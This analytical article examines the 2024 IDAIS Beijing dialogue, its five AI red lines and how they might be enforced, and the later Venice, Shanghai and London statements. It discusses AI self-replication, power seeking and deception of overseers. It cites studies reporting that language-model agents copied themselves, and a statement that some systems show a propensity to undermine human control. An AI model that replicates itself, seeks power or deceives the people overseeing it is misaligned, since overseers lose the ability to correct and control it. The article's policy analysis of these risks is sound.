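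On the first day, scientists described their AI safety research agendas to one another and discussed how governments might regulate AI. The general subject was AGI, and Bengio told the Financial Times that "a core focus" was the red lines that governments should impose on powerful systems.

It is unclear how the group produced a text of about 600 words from these talks by the end of the day. A draft written in advance would explain the speed, and some demands closely resemble those made at Ditchley, but no participant seems to have described the drafting. An archived copy of the IDAIS statement is dated 11 March, the second day, and the group released the text in the days after the meeting. The signatories therefore had time to change the wording after meeting the officials, though there is no evidence that they did.

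### The red lines and how to enforce them

The signatories proposed five red lines. They described the list as incomplete and planned to add to it at later dialogues.

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should not be capable of copying or improving itself unless people have explicitly approved this and are helping. The limit applies to new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies.
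- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: an AI system should not be capable of launching cyberattacks on its own that do serious financial damage or comparable harm.
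- Deception: the people who design or regulate an AI system should not be open to repeated deception by it about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a system could cross them in a laboratory test without harming anyone. The line on power seeking concerns what a system does, which may become visible only once people are using it. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" do not set precise thresholds. The signatories asked for methods to make the lines measurable before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them.

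To enforce the lines, they wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, but did not say what those levels should be. Regulators in each country would adopt requirements in line with a global standard, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers could make their case for safety with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The Beijing signatories did not repeat the Ditchley demand for the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a line, but asked more loosely for governments to have "levers" to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.

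Registration had some support in China. Five days after the dialogue, a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would require the government to register "critical AI systems" and developers to have them tested every year, according to AI Safety in China. But the draft exempted free open-source models, which the Ditchley signatories had wanted governments to register.

The demand for a third of AI research and development budgets had less support, even among the convenors. Concordia AI reported that Ya-Qin Zhang suggested 10 per cent in a July 2024 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the same speech he called for clear red lines.

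### Did the organisers follow their own advice?

Guest and colleagues, including Heide, offered tentative advice in their 2023 guide and expected organisers to depart from it where the reasons for it did not apply.

| Advice | Followed in Beijing? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Include people from third countries | Yes | Signatories worked in Canada, Britain and Singapore as well as the United States and China |
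| Balance returning participants with new ones | Yes | 11 of the 24 signatories had also signed at Ditchley |
| Consider publishing a readout | Yes | The group released its statement in English and Chinese |
| Encourage joint technical work, not negotiation | Partly | Scientists shared research agendas, but the group also had to agree on a text |
| Invite nobody who officially represents a government | Partly | Chinese officials came on the second day |
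| Meet on neutral ground | No | The meeting was in Beijing, with a state-funded partner |
| Keep confidential who said what | Unknown | The organisers have published no rule |
| Use small working groups when discussion stalls | Unknown | There is no detailed programme |
| Provide translators or a glossary of technical terms | Unknown | The organisers have not named the working languages |

Guest and colleagues recommended a Chatham House norm, under which participants may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it. The participants' public comments are compatible with such a rule. Bengio, for example, gave his own impressions and attributed nothing to anyone else. But people often speak this way after a private meeting even without a rule.

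The guide is less definite about keeping attendance secret. It suggests that organisers might name only the people who would benefit from publicity, and say openly that they are doing so. SAIF and FAR.AI named the scientists but almost none of the second day's guests, and do not seem to have explained why.

Secrecy is a disadvantage for a group that wants governments to act on its recommendations. Guest and colleagues cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists discussed safety rules for genetic engineering. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, thought that inviting journalists had made the recommendations more legitimate, because nobody could dismiss them as the product of a secretive meeting. Guest and colleagues still thought that the benefits of confidentiality would usually outweigh this advantage. Confidentiality may have helped to bring officials to the Beijing meeting, but it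 also means that outsiders cannot check how they responded.

The hotel fits the guide's advice to choose somewhere comfortable where people can socialise. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues more fully for spending money on this. Its researcher interviewed people who had organised or attended unofficial dialogues and found that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in formal sessions but may speak more candidly in side conversations. A good hotel may also attract more senior people. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a dialogue session at $100,000 to $300,000. It also recommends funding FAR.AI because of IDAIS, so it has a stake in the argument. There is no public information about the cost of the Beijing meeting or the conversations between sessions.

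Guest and colleagues also advised against spending much time on military uses of AI, including cyberattacks, because discussing national security encourages people to think about beating a rival. But two of the Beijing red lines concern cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The signatories partly avoided the rivalry by applying the limits to every AI system, whichever country built it.

### What the officials' presence meant

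The Financial Times called the attendance of Chinese officials "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". Senior officials are unlikely to have met foreign scientists in the capital if their government objected to the dialogue, so their attendance is fairly good evidence that it approved of the forum. Their attendance is much weaker evidence that the government supported the red lines.

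FAR.AI went further and reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but it was one of the organisations behind the meeting and quoted no official. The officials could also express enthusiasm without committing to anything because, as Concordia AI pointed out, the statement is not binding.

Chinese officials gave little sign of a change in policy over the following weeks. On 24 March Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had attended the Bletchley summit, spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum, a high-level meeting with foreign experts and business leaders. He acknowledged that AI could threaten humanity's common interests but, according to AI Safety in China, announced no new official position. In May, China did not join the statement that governments issued at the AI summit in Seoul, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues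 on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025).

The official US–China talks in Geneva that month went badly. Ryan Hass, a China specialist and former US official, called them "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. There was no sign in Geneva that the Beijing statement had given the governments common ground.

Chinese leaders have since spoken more directly about loss of control. In July 2026, President Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a US research institute concerned with AI risk. His call is close to the signatories' concerns, but there is no evidence that the Beijing meeting, more than two years earlier, led to it.

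Reaching officials was still arguably worth the effort. Founders Pledge considers raising awareness of a problem among policymakers the strongest reason to fund unofficial dialogues, and gives the Beijing statement as an example of how to do it. It draws on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's research on Pugwash and the Soviet Union. Evangelista found that concentrated power in Moscow sometimes helped new ideas, because an idea the general secretary accepted could overcome opposition from powerful institutions. China has a similar party structure, but Founders Pledge says how far the finding applies there is "a major uncertainty".

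In their accounts of the second day, FAR.AI and the Financial Times mention only Chinese officials, so any Western government would have had to hear about the proposals from the scientists or from the published text.

### Participants and sceptics

The few published comments by participants are positive. Bengio called the meeting "an extraordinary opportunity" to bring together experts from China and the West. Toby Ord said he had attended and found "remarkable agreement" about AI safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). Ord was one of the signatories FAR.AI did not name as participants.

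The agreement is less remarkable if the organisers followed Guest and colleagues' advice to invite people who wanted to solve the problem and would engage constructively. Choosing participants this way improves the discussion, but it makes their agreement weak evidence of what AI researchers in either country think. Founders Pledge also warns that dialogues can promote one group of experts over the rest of their field.

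Others doubt that unofficial dialogues achieve much. Hass said he had heard this view inside government and since leaving it. R. David Edelman, another former US official and a participant in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua, replied that officials lack time for long discussions or detailed studies. He said outsiders can work through ideas for them, and governments can deny any connection with the results. This is a good defence of dialogues as a source of ideas, but deniability also makes their influence hard to trace, since a government that adopts an idea need not say where it came from. Founders Pledge, which supports such dialogues, accepts that self-promotion makes some claims about their past successes hard to evaluate.

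### Venice, Shanghai and London

SAIF kept the basic format at the next two meetings. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that participants in Venice spent the first half of the three-day meeting in September 2024 working on a statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. Venice was closer to the neutral ground that Guest and colleagues had recommended. But the meeting was less separate from government in one respect, because the signatories included Ong Chen Hui, whom the IDAIS website lists as an assistant chief executive of a Singapore government agency.

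The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was the most similar to the Beijing one. The scientists again agreed on a statement and then presented it to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety. In April 2026, scientists and governance experts met for three days at the Royal Society in London, where they drafted and signed a statement, Tsinghua IIIS reported. Neither Tsinghua institute mentions a session with officials in its account of the London meeting.

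The signatories in Venice built on the Beijing red lines. They wanted developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement", according to the text that Gardels reproduced. To make the lines easier to apply, they proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing one. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For more capable models, developers would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the probability of harm is low. The demand for a third of research spending became an eventual target for a set of global research funds.

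In Shanghai the signatories focused on deception and called for global red lines that others could verify, while in London they focused on people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, calls for thresholds on cyber capabilities that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and for a legal agreement to support those thresholds. It doesn't contain the phrase "red lines" or the demand for a third of research spending.

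The later statements also contain evidence that AI systems were approaching some of the red lines set in Beijing. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The London signatories wrote that some systems could carry out cyber operations that had once taken specialists weeks, and that AI was outperforming experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. They did not say whether any system had crossed a Beijing red line.

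### Later uses of the red lines

Researchers who study AI replication have made the most direct use of the Beijing text. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a team reported that existing systems could already copy themselves. The team connected a language model to tools and instructions so that it could act as an agent. Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), quoted the Beijing statement. A system passed the follow-up's test if it created a separate, running copy of itself with the same functions and without human help.

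This was narrower than the Beijing definition, which also covers self-improvement and the creation of new systems. But the Beijing definition concerns ability, so read literally, a system that passes the test has crossed the line, even though researchers arranged the experiment. Leading American developers had reported, in tests published in April, September and December 2024, that their systems could not replicate themselves. The Beijing signatories had not specified a test or named anyone to settle such a dispute.

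Campaigners and policy researchers have used the statement more loosely. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, told the Seoul summit in May 2024 that there was "an urgent need to broker consensus" on international red lines, in remarks Concordia AI published. He later signed the Shanghai statement. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the Beijing text as an example of experts from both countries acknowledging the same dangers. Siddiqui and colleagues used it as background for choosing topics that American and Chinese participants could discuss.

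The evidence that governments have used the red lines is much weaker. Ya-Qin Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had drawn on IDAIS statements when making policy, but FAR.AI published his remark without an example. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements and claims that unofficial dialogues have informed official negotiations. Its reference for that claim is the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, so the claim is not independent of SAIF.

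ITU also mentions the clearest limit on AI that Washington and Beijing have agreed on, their November 2024 understanding that humans, not AI, should control the launch of nuclear weapons. This was not one of the five Beijing red lines, and ITU does not connect it with IDAIS.
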